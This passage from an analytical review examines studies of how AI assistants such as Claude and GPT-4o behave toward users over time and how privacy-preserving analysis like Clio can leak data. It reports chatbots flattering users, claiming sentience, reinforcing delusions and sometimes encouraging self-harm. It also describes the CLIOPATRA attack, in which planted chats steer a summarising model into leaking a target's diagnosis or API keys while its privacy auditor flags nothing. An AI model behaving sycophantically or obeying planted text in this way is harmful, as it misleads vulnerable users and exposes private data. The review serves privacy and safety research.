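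The other findings are harder to interpret because each facet has only one answer per conversation. If Claude is warm and the user is cheerful, Claude may have cheered the user up, the user's mood may have made Claude warmer, or both may be reacting to a pleasant topic. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the user or Claude expressed a value first. Shao and colleagues say they can't examine what happens inside individual conversations from group-level results, and the Oxford group also worked from group-level results.

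In another Oxford result, absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to each other in Claude conversations much as they were in a separate study of everyday web browsing. Ordinary web pages don't adjust their tone to a visitor's mood, so at least some of these patterns can arise without an assistant that adapts.

In an earlier Clio study, from 2025, Anthropic found that users' mood typically became more positive during conversations about coaching, counselling, companionship and relationships. Anthropic saw this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. But a flattering assistant could also improve people's mood, and Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of the coaching and counselling conversations.

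Anthropic's test for sycophancy gives the same conversation to different models. Researchers could measure adaptation more directly by giving one model two versions of a conversation, identical except that one leaves out the user's objection, and comparing the next replies. A grader would then have to decide whether the objection contained a new fact that ought to change Claude's answer.

### Repeated exposure and memory

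Severe potential to distort beliefs occurred in 1 in 1,300 conversations, but this rate doesn't show whether those conversations were spread evenly across users or concentrated among a few. Suppose every user has 500 conversations. If every conversation carries the same risk, about 32% of users will have at least one severe conversation, and fewer than 1% will have more than two. If the problem instead affects only one person in 130, in a tenth of their conversations, each of those people will have about 50 severe conversations.

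Sharma and colleagues' clusters suggest that some people return to Claude repeatedly. One describes users who consult Claude about their health several times a day. Another describes users who keep "memory files" so that a romantic partner played by Claude carries over between conversations. But the clusters don't show how many conversations each person contributed.

When Anthropic's researchers studied personal guidance, they had some of the data needed to check whether sycophancy repeatedly affects the same people. They sensibly kept one conversation per user so that heavy users weren't counted many times, but the roughly 361,000 conversations they set aside came from people already in the sample. Suppose these were second conversations from 361,000 different people, and that any conversation has a 6% chance of involving a request for guidance. About 1,300 people would then have two guidance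 conversations. If sycophancy were spread evenly at 9%, about 11 of them would encounter it both times, compared with about 117 if it always affected the same people.

That count would need careful interpretation, because people who always ask about relationships would get sycophantic responses more often even if Claude treated everyone alike. Comparing only similar requests would reduce this problem but leave far fewer pairs.

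Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they chose a definition of disempowerment that could apply to one situation at a time. They recommend analysing several sessions together in future. In its summary, Anthropic adds that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

None of the four studies tests whether memory causes the behaviour. Claude's built-in memory reached the first consumer plan in October 2025, so it can't explain the mirroring that Huang and colleagues found in February and March 2025, or the rise in disempowerment potential around June. In December 2025, when Sharma and colleagues drew their main sample, some paying users had memory and free users did not. By the time of the pilot, every consumer plan had it.

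Anthropic could add a facet that records whether memory was on and compare conversations with and without it. But people who pay for Claude differ from those who don't, and people who leave memory on may want a more personal assistant than those who turn it off. The classifier could also make mistakes if it reads only the transcript. Suppose Claude agrees that a user's brother is unreliable because it remembers six months of broken promises. A classifier that can't see those memories might label the reply sycophantic, even though Claude had good grounds for it.

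Assigning memory at random would remove the differences between the groups. *Tailored to you* (2026) did this in an experiment on how personalisation affects people's closeness to a chatbot. Each participant had a control, memory or survey condition, which determined how much personal data the chatbot kept or could use.

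## Studies that follow the same people over time

Experiments that assign memory at random need volunteers and time, whereas companies already hold long records of ordinary users' conversations. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have used such records to study how people's use of an assistant changes with experience. These studies mostly measure the user, and researchers studying how an assistant changes with one person have relied on chat histories that people gave them.

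### Following 12,000 Copilot users

Hicke and Tomlinson studied English-language conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. The records didn't show when anyone had first used the chatbot, so the researchers left out everybody who appeared in the first three months and treated the rest as new. They then drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and a similar number who were active for 50 days or more. Otherwise, people who tried Copilot only a few times would have dominated the sample. The sample contained 812,650 conversations from 11,905 people. The researchers used a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day to track how overall use of Copilot was changing.

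GPT-4o-mini labelled each conversation by purpose, subject, and whether Copilot had completed the task. The researchers divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

Individual users changed little over time. The complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6–10%, and their rate of completed tasks rose by 0–2%. The corresponding changes across the whole population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Messages per conversation rose across the population but fell among moderately active individuals.

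Newcomers account for much of the contrast between the earlier and later populations. People who joined later and were active on only one to four days had little time to change, yet they already behaved like the later population. Heavy users also differed from light users in their earliest conversations, so most of that difference didn't come from practice.

The change in any average over time has three parts. If *s* is the share of the final users who were there at the start, then

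change in average = *s* × (change among those who stayed) + *s* × (their starting level − everyone's starting level) + (1 − *s*) × (newcomers' level − everyone's starting level)

Survivorship bias means mistaking a change in who uses the assistant for a change in how it treats individual users. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant flatters users in 10% of conversations in January. The rate is 14% for the users who will still be there in June, perhaps because people who enjoy flattery tend to stay, and it never changes for them. If they make up half of June's users and the assistant flatters newcomers 10% of the time, the average rises to 12% in June even though the assistant treats nobody differently from before.

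Following individuals removes the second and third parts, but changes in different directions can still cancel out in the average. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that this may have happened among their users. To check, they would have to measure how much the individual changes vary.

Such studies would also need a better measure of the chatbot's conduct. The closest measure Hicke and Tomlinson had was task completion, which was their weakest label. When the two researchers labelled 300 conversations from the public WildChat collection, they agreed on task completion in 62% of them, and their kappa was only 0.25 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Many of the disputed conversations contained no task to complete, as when a user just wrote "Hi". The researchers therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete the user's task was, rather than of how the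 chatbot behaved.

### Safeguards in the Copilot study

Before the researchers received the Copilot data, automatic filters removed details such as phone numbers, email addresses and credit card numbers. The classifiers ran on secure servers, and the researchers analyzed files that contained only labels and measurements. Every published figure covers more than 200 users.

Filters like these work best on details with a recognisable format and could miss a user's description of an unusual job. Keeping text out of the analysis files is a stronger protection, but those files were still sensitive, as were OpenAI's labels for emotional cues. The files covered an average of 68 conversations per person, with subject labels that included health, religion, job-seeking and pornography.

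Under the 200-user minimum, a pattern confined to 1% of the sample, or about 119 people, was too small to report.

Outsiders can't easily repeat this work on public data. WildChat has no user accounts, so Hicke and Tomlinson linked its conversations by scrambled internet addresses, but people can share an address or use more than one. Automated prompts that reuse a template also make up 39% of the full collection. Even light WildChat users had high rates of programming and creative writing, and WildChat users overall most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

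### Experience with Claude

In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged whether each sampled conversation had succeeded. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site that reproduces the report's figures, the success rate was 73.1% for longer-term users and 66.7% for newer ones.

Anthropic then tested whether differences in what people asked could explain the gap. Its regression without controls put the gap at about 5 percentage points. Comparing only conversations about the same narrowly defined task reduced it to about 3 points. Adding controls for the model, type of use and country brought it to about 4. The kind of task therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all.

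Although the title suggests change over time, the study used conversations from a single week in February 2026 and followed nobody. This creates a problem that more controls can't solve, because

time since sign-up = date of conversation − date of sign-up

When every conversation comes from the same week, people with more experience are always people who joined earlier, so Anthropic can't separate what they learned from what made them early adopters. Following one group for a year would keep their sign-up date fixed, but Anthropic would release new models during that year, and those could be why the success rate rises. Analysts would need to compare people with different sign-up dates on many dates, or replay old requests with the model held fixed.

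Anthropic also points out that its sample leaves out people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 1,000 people join, and half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%. A year later, 90% of the first half and 45% of the second are still using Claude. The remaining 675 people succeed 73.3% of the time, compared with 70% for a new group identical to the original, even though no individual has improved.

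Alternatively, Claude may have served longer-standing users better because it knew more about them. Some paying users had the memory feature by February 2026, and people with older accounts had more past conversations for it to draw on. That would be a welcome kind of per-user divergence. Anthropic doesn't list memory among its controls, so the study can't show whether these users had learned to use Claude better or Claude had more information about them.

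Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is an average of 1.7 sessions per person, too few to follow most people's progress. Anthropic did group sessions by user when it calculated the uncertainty in its main results on Claude's activity, so that one person's sessions did not count as independent evidence.

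This study measured what the assistant did, unlike most studies of this kind. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. Each prompt led Claude to take about 5 actions and write about 600 words in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session.

Much of that difference comes from what experts work on. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more text. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more text. The unadjusted differences were 140% and over 400%.

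Even the adjusted difference isn't good evidence that Claude favours experts. The expertise rating depends partly on how precisely the user gives directions, and a precise instruction is a different request from a vague one. It also depends on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so a session that goes badly may make the user look like a novice. Novice sessions met Anthropic's strictest standard of success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher, and some of that gap may come from how expertise was rated.

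One advantage of Claude Code for this kind of research is that software automatically records events such as code changes. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code had a recorded code change.

### ChatGPT cohorts and the clean room

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard, examined how use changed among people who had joined at different times. It found that non-work messages had grown faster than work messages. The work share fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Unlike on Copilot, new users alone did not explain the shift, because use also changed within groups of people who had joined at the same time.

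A change within such a group, or cohort, still doesn't show that any member changed. Suppose a cohort has two members. One sends 10 work messages every month. The other sends 10 personal messages a month at first and 40 later. The work share falls from 50% to 20%, although neither person has changed what they use ChatGPT for. This matters because OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that cohorts became more active over time.

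Chatterji and colleagues also related people's messages to their employment and education, which ChatGPT's records don't reliably contain. They did this in a data clean room, a restricted computing environment where analysts can query two matched sets of records without seeing any individual's records. According to Harvard's D3 institute, which studies digital business, an outside vendor held the data and allowed only aggregate queries approved in advance. Software had already removed personal details from the messages, and automatic classifiers had then labelled them. Every result covered a group of at least 100 users.

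Approving queries in advance helps stop analysts from getting around any minimum group size by comparing overlapping groups. If an analyst could ask for the average of 101 people and then the average of the same group without one member, they could calculate that member's value from the two results.

A company could use a clean room to study whether ChatGPT responds differently to different groups. For example, it could compare how often ChatGPT recommends seeing a professional when people with and without a degree describe similar problems. Chatterji and colleagues classified users' messages, but this study would also need to classify ChatGPT's replies. Every combination of group and request would need at least 100 users, and the results would cover only people whom the vendor could match to an outside record.

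### Two weeks of students' conversations

Researchers outside the companies can study an assistant's full replies if users share their conversations. Jain and colleagues obtained the student chat histories for their sycophancy tests this way.

The volunteers were an unusual group, all students at US colleges who already used chatbots at least four days a week. More than 500 people completed the screening survey, and the researchers invited 80. Of these, 50 signed up, and 38 finished the study and passed its attention checks. Each was asked to use the study's chatbot, which ran GPT 4.1 Mini, for any text question they would normally ask an AI, and received $75.

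The students each sent between 14 and 277 queries and could delete any exchange they wanted to keep private. Only six deleted anything, for a total of 14 queries. Either the students had little to hide or they took their most private questions elsewhere. The second possibility matters more for research on personal advice because the missing questions would be the most relevant.

Four of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested read conversations that a different model had held. Only GPT 4.1 Mini read its own. With no history, it gave sycophantic replies 73% of the time. Adding its history with a student raised that rate by 4 percentage points, and adding a short memory profile raised it by 16. These increases are smaller than those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT 4.1 Mini's high starting rate left less room for an increase.

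The result for Llama 4 Scout also has a selection problem. The full history raised its sycophancy by 25 points, the largest effect of that kind in the study. But the model produced nonsense with 38% of the histories, and the researchers had to exclude them, so the 25-point increase applies only to the rest.

Students also rated how well political explanations written with and without their history matched their views, and they rated the two differently 48% of the time. Some of that is random variation, but the study doesn't show how much, because students never rated two explanations that were both written without history.

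### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Two weeks of a student's questions are unlikely to include the worst outcomes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which the user and the chatbot build up a false belief together, for example that the user has awakened a conscious machine. The researchers found participants through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Some of the logs came from relatives, and one participant had died by suicide.

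The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Flash checked every message for 28 features, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient. In a test of 560 labels, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time, though its agreement on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was barely better than chance.

Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Romance may keep people talking, or people already deep in a conversation may be more likely to turn to romance.

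Moore and colleagues read all the messages that Gemini flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. For violent thoughts, they report both 17% and 33% as the share of cases in which the chatbot was encouraging, so that rate is uncertain.

These figures don't show whether the chatbots treated the 19 people differently from anyone else, because the study had no comparison group and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Some of the features are common in ordinary conversation. For example, a message counts as sycophantic if it restates what the user said to show understanding, which 36.3% of chatbot messages did. Applying the same labels to ordinary GPT-4o conversations would show which features are unusual.

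Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of the messages in these logs to study who was influencing whom. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, and then fitted a model of this form:

log-odds that a user's message is delusional = user's baseline + influence of the user's earlier messages + influence of the chatbot's earlier messages

A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Log-odds express probability on a scale where adding 0.69 doubles the odds. Each delusional message adds influence, which then fades by a constant proportion every turn. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

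| Direction of influence | Strength of push (log-odds) | Half-life in turns | Left after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's own earlier messages had a lasting one. Averaged over all its messages, the chatbot's influence on itself added 1.09 to the log-odds of another delusional message, roughly tripling the odds. The other three influences averaged between 0.24 and 0.39. Chatbots may therefore sustain a delusion more by staying consistent with their own earlier messages than by echoing the user.

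The model fitted the data much worse when Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbot's messages therefore help to predict what the user says next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages, but this doesn't show that they cause it. If a conversation turns to mysticism for an hour, both sides will produce more delusional messages, and the estimated influence could reflect the shared topic.

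Some of the pattern could also come from how the messages were labelled. The labelling model saw the three messages before each one it judged, so a delusional message from the chatbot may have led it to label the user's ambiguous reply as delusional. Human raters judged, by majority vote, that about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional were not.

The strength of the user's influence on the chatbot varied considerably between participants, with a standard deviation of 2.39 around the average of 5.68. The chatbots apparently mirrored some people's delusions much more readily than others'. But 19 people are too few to measure this variation well, and they didn't all use the same model. Mehta and colleagues don't know which model eight of them used.

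A company could apply their method to its records while exposing little text, because once the messages are labeled, the method uses only the labels and their order. Mehta and colleagues suggest producing the labels with a system such as Clio. The company would still have to keep each conversation's labels in order and link these sequences to users.

### Who is missing

Following a random sample works poorly for rare problems. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 12,000 people would include about eight such users in a given week, far below a minimum group size of 200. Researchers would have to follow about 286,000 people to expect 200. Moore and colleagues reached 19 people with severe experiences by going to places where such people gather.

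Donated logs may over-represent spirals that ended or became serious enough for a family to step in, because the donors are self-selected. People join a support group after they conclude that a chatbot has harmed them, so someone who still believes that ChatGPT has helped them discover faster-than-light travel has no reason to join. Sharma and colleagues found favourable ratings among misled Claude users, which also suggests that many affected people would never volunteer.

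With consent, researchers can read one person's story in full, which an aggregation threshold is meant to prevent. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details and didn't release the transcripts, but they did publish a short summary of each participant's log. Some participants had already appeared in news reports. The logs can also describe partners, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part.

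Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking volunteers about their experience and comparing their answers with their records. Anthropic's terms for Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude conducts research interviews with users, allow something close to this. For interviews since 23 March 2026, the company may combine a person's answers with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries" of their Claude usage. It may also analyse repeat interviews with the same person together to see how their views change. Researchers could use such data to check whether Claude disagrees less with people who say it always agrees with them. The terms don't show that Anthropic has done such a study.

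A company could reduce self-selection by inviting a random sample of users to share their full histories for research. Many would refuse, and those with the most private conversations would probably refuse most often. The company could check how unusual the volunteers were by comparing coarse totals for people who agreed and people who refused, such as how often each group discussed relationships. But that would mean analysing the conversations of people who had declined to take part.

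## Whether published summaries can be traced back to a person

Anthropic has published 1,250 transcripts from Anthropic Interviewer after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), AI agents with web search compared scientists' accounts of their projects with published papers and linked 6 of 24 interviews to specific works. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to the whole collection and found 43 matches that held up under repeated checking, or 3.4%. The collection doesn't include the participants' identities, so the true success rate is uncertain.

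Each of those transcripts contained one person's full account of their work. Aggregate analysis leaves much less detail to match against the web. Researchers have tested whether this protects people well enough, using copies of such systems and data that Anthropic has released.

### What counts as a privacy failure

In August 2026 Anthropic published a threat model for the data it shares with outside researchers. A threat model sets out what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. Anthropic lists four harms:

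- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, for example by showing that they discussed their bankruptcy with it;
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness, even if the data never states it;
- learning something sensitive about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation;
- linking a recognisable organisation to something it hasn't made public, such as a planned product.

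An attacker can cause these harms without narrowing a group down to one person. Anthropic points out that a list of twenty possible people matters much more if the cluster is about ending a relationship than if it is about swimming. Anthropic doesn't count facts about very large groups as harms, however sensitive the subject. For example, nobody learns anything about a particular person from the fact that some Claude users are looking for a job.

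Anthropic imagines the attacker as a "motivated intruder", a standard from the UK's data protection regulator. This is a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public source to do it. Anthropic also assumes the intruder has the most capable AI models and full knowledge of how the study worked, but knows only what a member of the public could reasonably find out about users. This excludes much of what a spouse or colleague knows, even though they have the most reason to look.

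Anthropic checks each release against three criteria in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The draft updates an opinion from 2014. Its public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

| Criterion | What it requires |
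|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of attributes in the data belongs to only one person |
| No linkage | Nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere |
| No inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data |

The last criterion needs the most explanation. Suppose a company reports that most people who ask its assistant about knee pain are over 60, and someone concludes that a neighbour with a bad knee is probably over 60. That conclusion is about one person, but it would have been the same if the neighbour had never used the assistant. The EDPB suggests testing for this by producing the release again without the person's records. If the conclusion still follows, it didn't come from their data. (Differential privacy turns the same comparison into a mathematical limit.)

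Totals can fail this test when someone can subtract them to work out a hidden one, which pre-approved queries guard against in a data clean room. Anthropic describes a similar gap in its own releases. If 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration, even though Clio hid that category for being too small. Anthropic counts this as harmful only if it leads to one of the four harms listed above, which is reasonable as long as nobody knows whose conversations are in the cluster.

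Under the draft guidelines, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it, so a method that identifies even one person counts as a successful attack. The guidelines make an exception for attackers who can't tell when they are right. Someone who estimates the salary of everybody in a large organisation and gets one right, without knowing which, hasn't identified anyone.

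The guidelines are less strict about how an attack might happen, because they count only methods that somebody is reasonably likely to use. A release can therefore be legally anonymous even if an attack on it is theoretically possible. The board expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster, so more methods will probably become reasonably likely.

### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the clusters from its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which studies privacy by attacking systems. The lab had two weeks to try to identify users or cause any other harm in the threat model. It started with $1,000 in Claude credits and could ask for more. It identified no users and found no violation of the threat model, which Anthropic has since revised.

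The lab did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. Programming tools often add their own text to the requests they send to Claude. When many unrelated people use the same tool, that text appears in many conversations, and Claude can repeat enough of it in a cluster description to identify the tool. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a violation, because the lab couldn't connect the project to an identifiable person, small group or organisation. Anthropic also thinks a company's private tool is very unlikely to show up this way, because many unrelated people would have to use it and the pilot excluded business customers.

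Anthropic plans to respond anyway by substantially raising the minimum number of users per cluster, changing how Claude writes descriptions so that they repeat fewer distinctive phrases, and trying the lab's linking method on future releases.

The audit is good evidence that a stranger can't easily work back from these clusters to a person. But the auditors had only two weeks, and the clusters are now public, so later attackers will have years and better models. The auditors also had a harder task than some attackers would, because unless they happened to know people who had used Claude that spring, they had to start with a cluster and look for a person. A husband who was suspicious of his wife could use what he knew about her to look for a matching cluster.

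The auditors also worked only with finished results, so they could not test what happens when an attacker adds conversations to the data before Clio analyses it.

### Planted secrets in cluster descriptions

Researchers can measure leaks more directly by planting secrets in conversations and checking whether they appear in the summaries. In *CanaryBench* (2026), Deep Mehta of Adobe generated 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics and planted "canaries", such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in many of them. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples from it.

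At least one canary appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries. Each description quoted only a few conversations, so only 51 of 1,835 canaries (2.8%) leaked. None leaked after Mehta withheld every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and had software mask anything in the descriptions that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary.

Mehta didn't test the two protections separately, but masking must have prevented most of the leaks. The 32 clusters large enough to publish still contained 1,699 canaries in total. In the first run, all but two of the clusters with canaries had leaked. If the software formed the same clusters both times, at least 30 of the 32 would have leaked again without masking.

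A minimum group size therefore gives little protection if the description quotes the group's members. Masking was also easier here than it would be in practice, because the software was set up to recognize the canaries. It would miss a phrase such as "the only vet on the island".

These results show that privacy depends heavily on how the description is written, though they don't measure Clio, in which Claude paraphrases instead of quoting. If an attacker could influence how the description is written, a large group would offer little protection.

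### How the Cliopatra attack works

*CLIOPATRA* describes an attack of this kind. Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai, Emiliano De Cristofaro and Peter Kairouz released the paper in March 2026 and revised it for that year's NeurIPS machine learning conference.

The attacker chooses a person they already know a few facts about and uses fake accounts to plant chats that resemble one the person has probably had. If Clio puts the person's chat in the same cluster, the cluster reaches the minimum size even though only one of its chats is genuine. The planted chats also contain text meant to make the model include details from the genuine chat in the cluster description, which the attacker then reads.

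In *Research highlight*, a post on his privacy blog, Damien Desfontaines calls this a clever new version of an old attack. Specialists have known for decades that k-anonymity fails when the attacker controls the other members of a group.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio that they had built, not Anthropic's own system. They ran it on samples of WildChat and added 100 synthetic medical chats as targets, rather than attacking any real person's chats. Each target had an age, a gender, some symptoms and a disease, and the attacker tried to identify the disease from a list of 47. In the Claude configuration, Claude 3 Haiku summarised the chats, as in the original Clio, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the clusters.

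The results depend heavily on the setting. The table gives the main results, including some for a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen 3, a family of openly available models from Alibaba.

| Models running Clio | Chats analysed | Symptoms the attacker knew | Targets the attacker gave an answer for | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 39% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% | 100% |
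| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% | 100% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% | 100% |
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 81% |
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% | 98.4% |

The 39% in the first row includes many lucky guesses. When the attack failed, the attacker guessed from the target's age, gender and known symptom. Guessing alone was right 22% of the time, so reading Clio's output added 17 percentage points.

The second row is more worrying. The attacker answered only when a recognisable cluster that named a disease appeared. This happened for 17 of the 100 targets, and all 17 answers were right. (With so few answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence.) This attacker knows which answers to trust, so the European guidelines' exception for lucky guesses would not apply.

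The attack worked much less often in larger samples because they contained more genuine chats that could be grouped with the target's. With five known symptoms, the attacker could determine the disease for 26 of the 100 targets when Clio analysed 1,000 chats, 8 when it analysed 10,000 and 2 when it analysed 100,000. With only two successes in the largest sample, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. An attacker who knows five of someone's symptoms can also guess the disease correctly about half the time without Clio, so in these cases the attack mostly adds certainty.

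Each study in Anthropic's pilot analysed about 250,000 conversations, which is closer in size to the largest test than to the others. The 39% figure is therefore weak evidence about the data Anthropic has released. It is more relevant to a small study, such as one limited to users whose assistant has endorsed a delusion.

### Why Clio's own checks missed the leaks

Clio's last automated layer is a model that scores each description for privacy. Annamalai and colleagues gave this auditor all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had confidently learned a disease, across four families of models. It flagged none of them and gave 58% the best possible score. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor made no difference.

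The auditor roughly followed its instructions, because a description of a 47-year-old man with lung cancer and swollen lymph nodes could fit thousands of people. But the description reveals a diagnosis to somebody who already knows a 47-year-old man with swollen lymph nodes and knows that his is the only genuine chat in the cluster. A model given only the description has no access to either fact. Tamkin and colleagues' figure of 98% accuracy for the auditor came from an easier test.

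The first layer also let personal details through before any attack, with Claude 3 Haiku's summaries of the target chats including the disease 49% of the time, the gender 53% and the age 22%. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the summary. Anthropic wants to know what people ask about, and a summary that omitted every illness would be useless for studying health questions. Clio's instructions mention names, locations and contact details, but not diagnoses. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic has claimed to protect privacy in a much broader sense.

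They also tried the attack on API keys, which are passwords that let software use an online service. In 100 template chats, a user included a key while asking for help building an app. With Claude running Clio on 1,000 WildChat chats, the attacker recovered 56% of the keys. The template asked for the key to appear exactly as written, so the result shows that the attack works on other kinds of secret, but not how often it would succeed.

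Annamalai and colleagues argue that systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have similar weaknesses, though they did not attack those systems. OpenAI's method of assigning conversations to fixed categories is harder to exploit because there is no written description to manipulate. But an attacker could still fill a target's group with fake accounts to reach the minimum of 100 users, then subtract the fake accounts' known answers from the published total to find the target's. A simple count of how often an assistant flatters people would have the same weakness if it covered small enough groups.

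### Could someone do this to real data?

In the experiments, the data always included the target's chat and enough planted chats. Anthropic replies that a real attacker could not arrange this. It announces the sampling period only after a study, so the attacker would have to plant chats without knowing when to do so or what the research question was. Enough of the planted chats would have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster, and pass automated and human review. Anthropic considers the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

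Sampling is the strongest part of this reply. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 1,000 (an invented figure). An attacker would need to plant about 50,000 chats to get about 50 of them into the sample. The target's chat also has to be in the sample, and planting more chats can't raise that one-in-1,000 chance. If the attack then succeeds 2% of the time, the overall chance of exposing a given chat is 1 in 50,000.

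Some attackers could plant chats on that scale. Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes an operation by people affiliated with Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities. At its peak, the operation sent Claude nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. At that rate, 50,000 short chats would take less than half an hour. But this was a large commercial operation with a valuable goal, and it doesn't show that anyone would spend as much to learn one person's diagnosis. The pilot also sampled only Claude's consumer plans, so it would not have included chats sent through the programming interface.

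Annamalai and colleagues have a better answer to the objection that an attacker would not know about the study. They argue that giving outside groups access creates insiders who do. Members of the groups in the pilot knew the questions because they had written them. The timing was also partly predictable. Anthropic chose a period for METR's study that included the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare use before and after. Somebody who knew the study's purpose could have guessed roughly when to plant chats.

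Anthropic considers two attackers, an outsider who plants chats and a malicious researcher who designs a study to expose people. It argues that the outsider doesn't know enough and that the researcher never handles the data. Neither argument covers a researcher who also plants chats, or who tells someone else the study's questions. Trying each study on WildChat first would not reveal the plan, because the planted chats would be in Claude's traffic. However, such a researcher would be a known person with a contract and a reputation to lose, and would still have to get past the random sampling.

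Human review is harder to assess. Annamalai and colleagues tested a version of the attack designed to produce descriptions that look harmless. In the Claude configuration, with 1,000 chats and five known symptoms, it exposed 25 of the 100 targets, compared with 26 for the ordinary version, and about 15% of its descriptions still contained an age, gender or symptom. This is evidence that a reviewer might miss the leak, but the study did not test Anthropic's reviewers, who read every cluster in the pilot and would also see whether it made sense alongside the others.

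Desfontaines had anticipated much of this argument. He suggested that Clio might be safe enough in practice because Anthropic sampled conversations and did not share the results publicly. But he objected that Anthropic's original privacy analysis relied on neither and presented Clio as safe by design. The 2026 threat model addresses part of this objection by listing random sampling and the attacker's ignorance as protections. However, Anthropic has now made the pilot's clusters public.

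A live trial could largely settle the dispute. Anthropic could use test accounts to put invented target chats into real Claude traffic and invite two outside teams to try to expose them, with the usual sampling, clustering and human review in place. One team would know nothing about the study, and the other would know its questions and approximate dates. If the informed team did much better, Annamalai and colleagues would be right about insiders. If both teams failed, Anthropic's confidence would look justified.

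Random sampling would exclude nearly all the targets, so the trial would need to include them in the sample deliberately and account for the sampling rate separately. With 300 targets and no exposures, the true exposure rate for chats in the sample would probably be below 1%. Outsiders could work out the overall risk only if Anthropic also published its sampling rate, or at least a range.

Such a trial could also show how much the planned increase in minimum cluster size would help. If a cluster needed 1,000 users, an attacker would have to supply about 999 accounts, and the target's summary would have only a 5% chance of being among the 50 that Claude reads. Anthropic promised higher minimums because of the open-source project, but they may help more against planted chats.

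### What changes when a study follows people

Anthropic's threat model assumes a fresh random sample for each study, and the company would revisit that model if its studies followed the same people over time. Measuring per-user divergence requires such linked data, so the audit and the threat model offer little reassurance about its privacy.

Each additional observation makes a person's record more distinctive. If a study put each user's main topic into one of ten categories every month for six months, there would be a million possible sequences. In a group of 50,000 people, many would probably have a unique sequence, even if each category contained thousands of people every month. Releasing the sequences would fail the European test for record isolation. Releasing only the monthly totals would pass, but researchers could not tell from the totals alone whether the same people were affected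 each time.

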